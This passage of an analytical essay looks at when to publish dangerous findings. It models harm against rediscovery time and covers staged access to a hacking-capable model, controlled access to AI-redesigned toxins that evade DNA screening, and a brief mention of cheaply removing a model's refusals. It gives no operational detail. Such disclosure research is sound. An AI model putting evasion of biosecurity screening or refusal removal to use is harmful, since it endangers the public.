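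Outsiders found the technique in the late 1980s. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988, and the same year Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method a year later in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, though it isn't clear whether Shamir's demonstration had helped him. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described an attack that could break DES in a few minutes on a personal computer if the cipher used only eight of its sixteen rounds. Their later attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

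The secret probably lasted longer than Google's because IBM and the NSA didn't announce it, and because far fewer people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. While it lasted, users of DES had a defence against an attack they had never heard of. But designers of other ciphers got no warning, and because IBM would not explain the design of DES, many people suspected the company had hidden a weakness in it.

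It took sixteen years for someone to publish the technique, but others may have found it earlier without saying so. IBM's own team had stayed silent, and Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith revealed what his team knew only shortly before the book went to the publishers. A foreign intelligence agency could have found the technique in 1980, and it would have had just as much reason to keep quiet.

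### GPT-2 and the argument that someone else will publish

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a model rather than a method. It described its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, trained and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019, nine months after the announcement.

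The students knew from OpenAI's publication what kind of model to build. Their success shows how hard it is to keep a model exclusive once its method is public, but not how long others would have needed to find the method.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave publication by other researchers out of their test because they reject the argument that publishing does no harm if another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, dangerous methods come out early even though all the teams might prefer to wait. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Google's request to other teams follows the same idea, and *T* would have been longer if Schrottenloher had agreed to the request.

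But a researcher predicting the effect of one publication has to consider what other people will actually do. Neither Schrottenloher nor the Brown students withheld their work. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is more useful for a professional body or a group of companies that can agree on a rule and expect most members to follow it.

### How quickly open models catch up

The leading AI companies now keep many of their training methods secret, so outsiders can only estimate how long it takes others to match the results. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. They found that since January, the open models had trailed by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found a lag of three months.

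How far open models lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it closer to eight months. That comparison relies on private tests, which may exaggerate the gap if the companies that host open models run them poorly.

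Some advances took longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, but R1 didn't quite match o1-preview on these tasks.

A team can match a model's ability without finding the same method. It may have used more computing power, better data or a different method, or trained its model on the closed model's answers. The lag is also measured between releases, and a company may have used a method internally for months before releasing the model. The original method can therefore stay secret for much longer than four months.

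Which of these periods matters depends on the harm. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to write malicious software, the model's ability matters, however the developers produced it. If the worry is that a rival will use the method to build a still more powerful model, the method itself matters, even after the rival has matched an older model.

The open developers also read what others publish. If every company stopped publishing, the open developers would probably fall further behind, so the four-month lag can't show how long a method would stay secret under stricter rules.

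### Leaks and people who change jobs

People can also obtain a secret without discovering it themselves. Swire (2015) argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets which might once have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. He is a law professor who took part in a review of US intelligence, and he writes mainly about surveillance programmes.

He gives several reasons in a preview for Just Security. Anyone can now post documents online, whereas in 1971 Daniel Ellsberg struggled to find a newspaper that would print the Pentagon Papers. Intelligence agencies rely more on contractors, who move between employers and may feel little loyalty to any of them. Some have listed the names of classified programmes in their online CVs. Outsiders can also combine small clues more easily, much as Schrottenloher did with the Google team's papers.

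Swire supports his argument with examples and does not measure how long secrets last, so his "half-life" is a metaphor. Some of his reasons also apply to AI companies. For example, they hire from the technology industry, whose workers he describes as more sympathetic to leakers than intelligence officers are. Others apply less well. An employee who thinks a surveillance programme is illegal may want the public to know, but few people have that motive for revealing a training method.

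Someone who joins a competitor can help it without taking any documents. They remember which approach worked and which ones failed, and a few words can save the new employer months of experiments. The competitor then has its own reasons to keep the method secret. Well-funded companies may therefore learn of a method years before a small criminal group does, and publication would help the criminals much more than the companies.

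## How does the lifetime of a finding change the costs and benefits of publishing?

When somebody publishes a method that a criminal group would have needed years to learn, the group can use it years earlier. The harm the group does in that time depends on how long the method keeps working and whether publication also helps people defend themselves. A small model that combines these factors is only an illustration, because several of its inputs are assumptions, but it shows which inputs matter most.

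### Adding up the harm

Let *h* be the harm attackers would do in one month if they had the finding and every target were still exposed. Exposure falls at a steady monthly rate, *d*₀ while the finding is secret and *d*₁ once it is public. Attackers rediscover a secret finding at a monthly rate *r*. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by a half-life in months gives the corresponding rate.

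If the finder publishes at once, the harm in month *t* is *h* times *e* to the power of −*d*₁*t*. Over all future months it adds up to

*h*/*d*₁.

If the finder stays silent, exposure falls more slowly, but attackers can do nothing until they rediscover the finding. The chance that they have done so by month *t* is 1 minus *e* to the power of −*rt*. Multiplying this chance by the harm they could do in that month, and adding up the months, gives an expected total of

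*hr* / [*d*₀(*d*₀ + *r*)].

Publishing does less harm than silence when

*d*₁ − *d*₀ > *d*₀²/*r*.

The left side is the extra speed at which targets disappear because defenders know about the finding.

Set *h* to 1 for a software bug, so that one unit of harm is a month of attacks on every target. Suppose that owners replace old machines fast enough to halve exposure every 60 months even without a patch. Publication adds a patch, which by itself halves exposure every 43 days if we treat Verizon's median time to fully fix a flaw as a half-life. Attackers rediscover the bug at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year. The total harm is about 2 if the finder publishes and 26 if the finder stays silent.

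The condition is easier to use in half-lives. The threshold is the square of the half-life of exposure under secrecy, divided by the half-life of rediscovery. Publishing does less harm than secrecy if the defence it sets off has a half-life shorter than this threshold. For this bug the threshold is about 25 months, so publishing would be worthwhile even if patching were very slow.

A long working life therefore strengthens the case for publishing a finding that defenders can act on. For example, without publication, building owners might halve the number of vulnerable master-keyed locks only every 20 years, while burglars rediscover the attack with a half-life of 10 years. Publication would then do less harm than secrecy if it led owners to replace the locks with a half-life under 40 years.

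### A method with no patch

A training method is different because publication doesn't remove any targets. Both rates are then the same, *d*, and publishing adds harm of

*h*/(*d* + *r*).

Shevlane and Dafoe give an older example of knowledge that helps attackers without helping defenders. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs wouldn't have helped either country protect its people from a nuclear attack.

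The fraction 1/(*d* + *r*) is a smoother version of the counterfactual window. It is never longer than the average working life, 1/*d*, or the average wait for rediscovery, 1/*r*. The added harm is therefore finite even if the method works forever (*d* = 0).

If the method loses half its usefulness every 60 months, like the unpatched bug, publishing adds about 25 to the harm when rediscovery has a half-life of 24 months. It adds only 2.8 when that half-life is two months, roughly the time an outsider took to match Google's quantum circuits after the announcement. If the method never lost any usefulness, the figures would be 35 and 2.9, so permanence increases the added harm by 40% when rediscovery is slow and by 3% when it is fast.

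| Finding | Harm after publication | Expected harm under secrecy | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug with a patch | 2 | 26 | 24 less |
| Method, rediscovery half-life of 24 months | 87 | 62 | 25 more |
| Method, rediscovery half-life of 2 months | 87 | 84 | 3 more |

The method does far more harm in total than the bug, but attackers would do most of that harm without the publication.

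A six-month embargo avoids about 22% of the added harm if the rediscovery half-life is 24 months, and about 88% if it is two months. But it prevents more harm in total with the longer half-life (5.3 units, compared with 2.5), because the finding is more likely to stay secret for the whole six months. The share of harm avoided is therefore a misleading way to compare embargoes, since it is higher for the shorter half-life, where immediate publication would add less harm.

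Follow-up work can make a method more useful after its release. If usefulness grows at a monthly rate *g* after release, the added harm is multiplied by *d*/(*d* − *g*). With *g* at half of *d*, the figures double to about 49 and 5.6. If *g* is as large as *d*, the total grows without limit, so the result depends on how many years are counted. With a 24-month rediscovery half-life, publishing then adds 33 over five years and 52 over ten. The formula leaves out the fact that real attackers eventually run out of targets, so actual harm would not grow without limit.

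The doubling also assumes that follow-up work starts only when this method becomes public, so early publication creates a lead that latecomers never make up. If the improvements come from progress in the whole field, a group that rediscovers the method later can use all of them at once. The added harm is then *h*/(*d* + *r* − *g*), or about 29 in the slow case instead of 49. DeepSeek's algorithm had follow-up work of both kinds. Other researchers could not have written variants of the algorithm before they knew about it, but the cheaper base models that people now use with it would have appeared anyway.

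### Long tails and bursts

Real exposure doesn't fall along a smooth exponential curve. The Qualys records suggest that about 9% of machines stay unpatched until their owners replace them. Including these machines in the model raises the harm from publishing the bug from 2 to almost 10, and they account for about four-fifths of the total. Publishing still does less harm than silence in this version of the model, but the advantage is much smaller.

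Attackers also work at an uneven pace. According to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, they used a public exploit for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used web programming tool, against more than 50 organisations within hours in December 2025. In an older measurement, the total number of exploitations grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the first year's attacks come in the first three months, but the total never levels off. An exponential curve understates both the early burst and the late attacks.

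In the model, *h* also has the same value whether attackers learn of the bug from a publication or find it themselves. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets when finders disclosed a vulnerability in full than when they disclosed it in a limited way. In the bug example, publication would do more harm than silence only if it made attacks more than 13 times as intense as secret use.

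### When attacks reveal the bug

The most doubtful figure in the bug example is the 26 units of harm under secrecy. It depends on the assumption that attackers who rediscover the bug can use it for years, against everyone, without a defender noticing. Rescorla assumes nearly the opposite in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, where attackers use a rediscovered bug privately for a while, somebody notices, the maker releases a patch, and public exploitation begins just as it would have after an early report.

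Let *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ be the cost of the private attacks, *C*ₚᵤᵦ the cost of the public ones, and *p* the probability of rediscovery. A researcher who discloses the bug causes *C*ₚᵤᵦ for certain. One who keeps quiet causes nothing unless an attacker finds the bug, in which case the cost is both amounts together. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

*p*(*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

Rescorla cites an estimate that attackers can use a bug privately for about a month before it leaks. Using that figure in the bug example, with the other inputs unchanged, cuts the harm under secrecy from 26 units to about 0.9. Secrecy then does less harm than publishing, which causes 2 units. Publishing does less harm only if attackers could work unnoticed at full scale for more than about five months on average, or if they rediscovered bugs at a rate above about 25% a year.

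Rescorla's own data came from a US database of flaws published between 1997 and 2002. If researchers were using up a limited supply of bugs, each new one should have taken longer to find, but he found only weak signs of this. His highest estimate was that half of a program's remaining bugs are found every two and a half years, or about 24% a year, and he could not rule out a rate close to zero. Even if attackers were sure to find every bug eventually, most people would rather suffer the harm later than now. At commonly used discount rates, discovery by attackers would have to do 12% to 52% more harm than an early report to make the report worthwhile. Rescorla thought that unlikely and concluded that the evidence did not show a net benefit from disclosure.

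The RAND figures led to a similar view in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), which discusses how the US government decides whether to report the bugs its agencies hold. If other people rarely find the same bugs, the process might be working well even if the government reports almost none of them. But Clary points out that RAND counted bugs that later became public, while the government worries about adversaries who find a bug and keep it secret.

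Two changes since these older analyses strengthen the case for disclosure. Faster patching reduces the harm from going public, as Rescorla expected. If exposure halves every 18 days, as in the first weeks of the Qualys records, the break-even rate of rediscovery falls from 25% a year to about 11%. AI has also probably pushed the actual rate above RAND's figure of 5.7% a year. The security writer Bruce Schneier says open-source models, too, are becoming very good at finding and exploiting flaws.

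Detecting misuse early matters much less for a training method than for a software flaw, because defenders can't respond with a patch. It might help the police find the criminals using the method, but others could still use it.

### Other models of disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two conflicting slogans. Computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". He sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in the case of open-source software and attackers in the case of military secrets. He uses the term "information sharing" for cases where it helps both a lot, and "public domain" for cases where it helps neither much.

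A training method can move between these categories when its rediscovery time changes, even if it stays useful for just as long. A method with a rediscovery half-life of 24 months resembles a military secret. If the half-life is only two months, the method is nearly public already, since publishing it gives attackers little and defenders nothing.

Swire also explains that secrecy works less well against repeated attacks. A hidden trap surprises the first attacker, but anyone who can easily attack again and again will learn where the traps are. Hackers can do this with firewalls, ciphers and mass-market software. For a training method, the closest equivalent to an attack is a rival's experiment. Pan and colleagues needed only $30 for theirs, so a method that works in small experiments should be hard to keep secret. Rivals have far fewer chances to discover a method that works only in training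 runs costing millions of dollars.

Setting a publication date for a software flaw can also put pressure on the vendor to fix it, regardless of how fast the flaw loses value. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long to protect a vendor from disclosure. The vendor's response affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. The deadline therefore helps determine *d*₁, which the simple model above treats as fixed. A training method has no vendor to put under pressure, so an embargo on one can't produce a repair.

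A more recent game-theoretic model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds software users who weigh the protection an update offers against the burden of installing it. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for a zero-day takes the hacker few resources. This agrees with Rescorla's result, because easier searches lead to faster rediscovery.

Rescorla is sceptical only of research into new examples of known kinds of flaw. He thinks research on new classes of vulnerability, and on defences, may well be worthwhile. In terms of the model, knowledge of a new class can speed up the removal of many bugs at once, including bugs that nobody has found yet.

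### Keeping the option to publish later

Someone who keeps a finding secret can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is published. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed a similar asymmetry in the development of natural land. If developers can't restore the land afterwards, and people may learn more about its value in the meantime, there is an extra reason to wait. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

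Suppose a method that may leak would bring benefits worth 1 a month and harm equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.4 a month. Benefits and harms both fade at the rates used above, with a rediscovery half-life of 24 months. Publishing now has an expected net value of about 2.5, because the benefit is slightly larger than the average harm of 0.9. If six months of study would reveal which level of harm is correct, the finder could wait and publish only if it is 0.4. Some of the benefit would be gone by then, but the expected value would rise to 5.8.

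With a rediscovery half-life of two months, publishing now is worth more than waiting (0.28 versus 0.10), because other people will probably have the method before the study ends. In this example, waiting is better only if the half-life is longer than about four months. Publication is equally irreversible in both cases, so irreversibility alone can't determine whether to wait.

Waiting also has no value of this kind if the finder learns nothing in the meantime. With the 24-month half-life, six months of such waiting reduce the expected value from 2.5 to 1.9. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the future arrives whether or not the development goes ahead. Some information about a training method arrives that way, for example from tests inside the company or from misuse of similar methods. But some comes only after publication,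 when other people try things the finder hadn't thought of.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that irreversibility is also a matter of degree. An effect may fade on its own, or people may be able to reverse part of it. Most of the effect of publishing a method with a two-month rediscovery half-life fades within a year, because others would have rediscovered it by then. The post adds that delaying can mean missing a window of opportunity. A warning about weak cryptography, for instance, is most useful before system owners decide when to replace it.

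A secret finding can also be stolen and leaked, which can be worse than rediscovery. Clary mentions that the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks revealed hacking tools stolen from US intelligence agencies. RAND's rate does not cover such thefts. They add to *r* in the model, but they can do more damage than an orderly publication on the same date, because the holder no longer chooses the time or the amount of detail, and the makers of the affected software may have had no warning. A holder can choose to publish later only if they can keep the finding secret until then.

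### Benefits that last as long as the harm

If *b* is the monthly benefit of a method and it fades at the same rates as the harm, the net effect of publishing is

(*b* − *h*)/(*d* + *r*).

A longer lifetime increases the size of the net gain or loss from publishing a finding, but it can't change a gain into a loss. The permanence of a method is therefore a reason to take the decision seriously, but not in itself a reason against publishing.

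Security research offers many examples of lasting benefits. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that papers describing attacks teach the designers of other systems what to avoid. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, but decades of experience have shown that designers who work in secret tend to build weaker systems. IBM's long silence about its attack on ciphers kept other designers from learning what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe leave wider benefits out of their test, including international scientific cooperation and civilian control of science. They add that outsiders need some openness to hold AI laboratories to account.

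A method's permanence counts against publishing it if honest users would soon have had it anyway and criminals would not. Suppose that, without publication, honest users would get the method with a half-life of two months and criminals with a half-life of 24 months. The benefit of publishing then lasts much less time than the harm, so the monthly benefit must be almost nine times the monthly harm to make up for it.

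Withholding a method can delay criminals more than honest users only if the honest users who find it keep it to themselves. If a second laboratory finds the method after two months and publishes it, criminals have it after two months too. This condition is more likely to hold for AI companies that keep their methods secret than for universities. Some honest users, such as small firms, academics and volunteers who maintain free software, also depend on publication as much as criminals do. Without it, they too wait a long time for the method, so a decision-maker who counts only large companies among the beneficiaries will underestimate the harm secrecy does.

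Even when the lifetimes match, *b* and *h* may be hard to compare. There is no agreed way to weigh cheaper training for thousands of companies against a small chance of many deaths.

### Counting on other researchers to publish

The value of *r* depends on whether it includes papers by other teams, which Shevlane and Dafoe leave out. Suppose that, without any publication, attackers would find the method with a half-life of 24 months, and that other researchers would publish it with a half-life of two months. A team that ignores the other researchers would estimate that its own paper adds about 25 units of harm, while a team that counts them would estimate 2.6. If every team counts the others and values the credit for being first at 5 units, each concludes that publishing is worthwhile, and together they cause about 25 units of harm for 5 units of credit.

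This supports the case for a common rule, but the rule's effect depends on how many teams follow it. If half of the other teams agree to withhold the method, one more team's silence prevents harm of only 4.7. If nine in ten agree, it prevents about 13, still little more than half of the full amount, because the few teams that refuse are enough to make the method public fairly soon. A researcher who withholds a finding because they expect the whole field to do the same may give up the benefits of publishing and prevent very little harm.

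Past and future publications also need different treatment, because an agreement could still stop a paper that nobody has written yet, but no rule can withdraw one already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a paper adds only a small step to the existing literature. But when Google withheld its circuits, the main clue had been public for five months, so a sensible estimate of *r* had to include the people who had read it.

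Shevlane and Dafoe's worry about small steps is still valid for anyone writing such an agreement. Ten papers may each shorten the wait for a method by only a month, so no single paper seems to matter, but together they make the method public ten months earlier.

### Deciding without knowing *h* and *r*

Researchers rarely know how much harm a finding could do or how soon attackers would find it. Swire accepted this about his own model in a comment on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, agreeing that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

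Some decisions don't require both *h* and *r*. If attacks would be about equally intense either way, *h* doesn't affect whether publishing a patched bug does less harm than silence. It matters when somebody has to weigh the harm against other kinds of benefits, or decide how much effort to put into the decision. For *r*, a minimum is often enough. If a team is confident that attackers would get a method within about a year on average anyway, publishing it adds at most about a year of harm at the full rate, unless follow-up work gives attackers a lasting lead.

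Using a single best guess for *r* can greatly underestimate the expected harm from publishing. Suppose a team thinks the rediscovery half-life is equally likely to be two or 24 months. The expected harm is the average of 2.8 and 25, or about 14. If the team instead averages the two rates and then uses the formula, it gets only 5. The slow case accounts for most of the expected harm, so a team that is unsure should give it more weight than its probability.

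Shostack's discussion with Swire gives a reason to expect faster rediscovery: an investor has to know more than the market to make money, but a hacker who can keep trying needs only enough information to get in. Likewise, criminals don't need a laboratory's exact training method if a cruder one gives them the same ability. Keeping the method secret therefore delays them only until they have an adequate substitute, which may be well before anyone works out the original.

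Waiting also gives the team evidence about how soon others will find the method. If six months pass and no one else finds it, the probability that it is in the slow case rises from 50% to 87%. The team can't be sure that no one has found it, since a rival or a criminal group might have done so and kept quiet. But an embargo that ends on a fixed date, regardless of what the team has learned, will tend to release the methods that nobody else was close to finding, and publishing those adds the most harm.

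## What can take the place of an embargo when no patch will come?

An embargo on a software bug normally ends when the maker has a patch ready or a deadline passes. Someone who withholds an AI training method has no such date to wait for, because nobody is working on a patch. Companies and researchers have tried other ways to decide when to release such a method and to whom.

### A head start for defenders

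On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and projects, including $1.5 million to the foundation behind the Apache web server.

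The partners were supposed to repair their software before models with similar abilities became widely available, which Anthropic calls giving defenders "a head start". The head start could only be temporary. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not trained the model to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working unsupervised. Competitors who make the same improvements can therefore expect to get it too, even if they learn nothing from Anthropic. The change was also sudden. Given flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, the previous model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

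Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model. Progress was slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 were waiting to be reported, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* includes flaws of every severity and reports that 97 of 23,019 candidates had been patched. By November, Anthropic's count of patched flaws had reached 629.

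Organisations that could repair their own code gained the most. Business customers using a weaker Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

How long the head start lasted is unclear. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But The Decoder's earlier report on the May results had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available and came close to Mythos Preview on most of the tests. If those tests are a good guide, Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was short. Still, OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers and can refuse requests or close accounts. Defenders lose more when somebody releases the weights of a comparable model,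 and Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. It argues that a company with the leading model loses little by waiting, and that the publicity helps it prepare for a commercial release. That may be true, but the flaws in Firefox are fixed whatever Anthropic's motives were. The choice of partners seems a more serious problem. Anthropic decided who got the model, and its first partners included some of the companies best able to protect themselves, although many other people also run their software. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

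In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far too many for a scheme that chooses each member carefully. On 6 October it announced that Glasswing members would move into a programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify. They get newer models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests.

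Anthropic had said it would release such models generally once it had better safeguards against misuse. It did not tie release to the number of flaws patched, so the head start could end with most flaws still unpatched. The decision was also not entirely the company's, since the US government at one point issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

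### Adaptation buffers

A year before Glasswing, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the name "adaptation buffer" for this kind of interval. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she defines it as the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to models that anyone can get. She argued against trying to keep such abilities away from criminals indefinitely. Because matching any given model gets cheaper every year, controls on a fixed level of ability would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

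She would use the buffer to prepare, and much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power grids, stockpile protective equipment or speed up vaccine production. They could lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of the ability. They could also start preparing earlier if tests of what models can do gave enough warning.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult. How much this matters depends on how quickly defences spread. Patches for many flaws reach most machines within weeks, so a few months can be enough. But the share of remote-login servers relying on the hash function SHA-1 halved only about every six years. At that rate, a four-month buffer would remove about 4% of the exposure, and a full year about 11%. A longer buffer also helps only if people use it. SHA-1's users had about twelve years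 between the first published attack and the first public collision, and many still hadn't switched by the end of that period.

She is also concerned that somebody may discover a technique, such as a training method, that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Anyone with a downloaded model could apply it as soon as it was published, leaving defenders no buffer. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek's training method working on a small free model within four days. If a new model is expensive to train, defenders have some time even when its developers publish everything, but if a cheap method works on existing models, they have time only if the finder waits to publish it.

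### Access by application

A finder can also share the details with only some people for as long as the danger lasts. Researchers at Microsoft settled on this approach in October 2025, two years after they found a weakness in how companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests.

These companies compare each order with known genes for toxins and viruses. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that this check missed it. According to The Tech (2025), a White House biosecurity official who had read their paper advised them not to distribute it.

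The team followed the practice of computer security and told the people who could fix the problem. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The first tests had covered only one toxin, so the team then tested redesigned versions of 72 proteins. After ten months of confidential work, it told the rest of the industry about the problem through a trade association and explained how to get the improved software.

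WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a small fraction of the redesigned proteins still got past the patch, and TMCnet's *AI Slips Past DNA Filters, Reveals "Zero-Day" in Biosecurity* puts the figure at around 3% of the most dangerous ones. Nobody knew how many of these would be harmful. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told WBHM that the team had not made any of the proteins, and that doing so might break the treaties against biological weapons. The patch also did not change the design tools, so people could still use the technique against any similar screening system.

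Wittmann says the team then spent 18 months to two years working out what it could publish. Some of the experts it consulted thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought such details should never be shared. The journal *Science* sent the paper to reviewers, who asked for some of the material the team had left out.

Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement the team settled on. A Geneva-based non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), keeps the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Researchers who are refused get a list of reasons and can reply. Microsoft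 paid for an endowment to fund the scheme permanently, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

To decide what to restrict, the team asked how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with free tools. It sorted the restricted material into three levels. The lowest contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds the record of which ones the screening caught, and the highest contains the code. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says in the podcast that asking what each item would add also allowed the team to publish more. The final paper includes a lot of information that was missing from the December 2024 version.

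IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, but it is hard to say when that will be. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), gave the patched software a harder test. Two of the four programs performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they again released their data only through IBBIS. Better design tools could also let an attacker produce new sequences instead of relying on the old ones, so the committee may find that the withheld data matter less even as the danger they illustrate grows.

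Leaks are a bigger problem for a lasting secret than for a short embargo. Suppose a hundred approved people hold the data and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of a leak is about 2% during a 90-day embargo and about 63% over ten years. A company that hosts a model can at least cut off a user who breaks the rules, as Anthropic can under its access programme, but IBBIS can't take back a file that somebody has copied. A training method may be even harder to control, because people who change jobs take the main idea with them.

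### Publishing part of a finding

Researchers can tell everyone the result but withhold the details needed to reproduce it, instead of choosing who can read their work. WBHM describes a team that tested whether an AI model built for harmless purposes could design chemical weapons. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The team published a warning but not the structures of the molecules.

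People who need a warning can often act on it without the technical details. Governments did not need a list of 40,000 molecules to start thinking about who should have access to such models, and owners of cryptocurrency did not need Google's circuits to know they should change their cryptography. But a warning without evidence may not persuade anyone. Alexanian says that people working on safe protein design found the Microsoft team's paper more convincing than earlier ones because it contained real data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found. They describe these flaws without naming the software, so they published hashes of the details. Google used a zero-knowledge proof for its circuits.

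Researchers who withhold the details of a bug can set a date for releasing them. Carlini and colleagues, for example, promise to reveal the details behind each hash at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. Researchers who publish only part of a lasting technique have no such deadline. They have to decide for themselves when to release the rest, unless somebody else works it out first, as happened with Google's circuits. Partial publication protects a method only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct, and researchers who already know that part are badly placed to judge how hard it is.

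Authors can also publish the defence before the attack. The Microsoft team did this when it gave DNA companies the improved software more than a year before the full paper came out. Similarly, a laboratory with a cheap way of removing a model's refusals could first publish a training procedure that makes refusals harder to remove. That would help developers with their next models, but it would not protect models that people had already downloaded. Some readers might also guess the attack from the defence.

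### A fixed delay

A fixed delay is simple to run because nobody has to judge applicants or agree on what counts as a sufficient defence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper presented this mainly as a way to keep a competitive edge.

If a company delays publishing a method for six months, criminals have to wait just as long whether the company is worried about them or about its competitors. But the motive affects which papers the company delays and whom it tells in the meantime. A company that fears competitors will hold back a cheaper way to train models even if nobody could do harm with it, and will publish a dangerous finding that has no commercial value. A company concerned about misuse would do the opposite, and would use the six months to warn the people who need to prepare. If a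 company delays its most profitable papers and briefs no outsiders, safety is probably not its main reason.

Six months is also an arbitrary period unless somebody has work to finish in it. If outsiders are slow to find a method, the delay prevents only a small share of the harm that publication adds. The finder could instead review the decision after six months and extend the delay if nobody else seems close to finding the method. But reviews can drag on. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who worked on the protein study, said the design tools tested in the study were two years old by the time the paper appeared. He wanted someone to repeat the tests every six months. The technique had remained relevant, but the measurements of how well defences worked against it were out of date.

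### Publishing at once

The case for publishing everything immediately is strongest when many people have to build the defence and nobody can identify them all in advance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software and watch for crashes. When researchers first used them on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now essential to defence, and one project runs them continuously on important open-source software.

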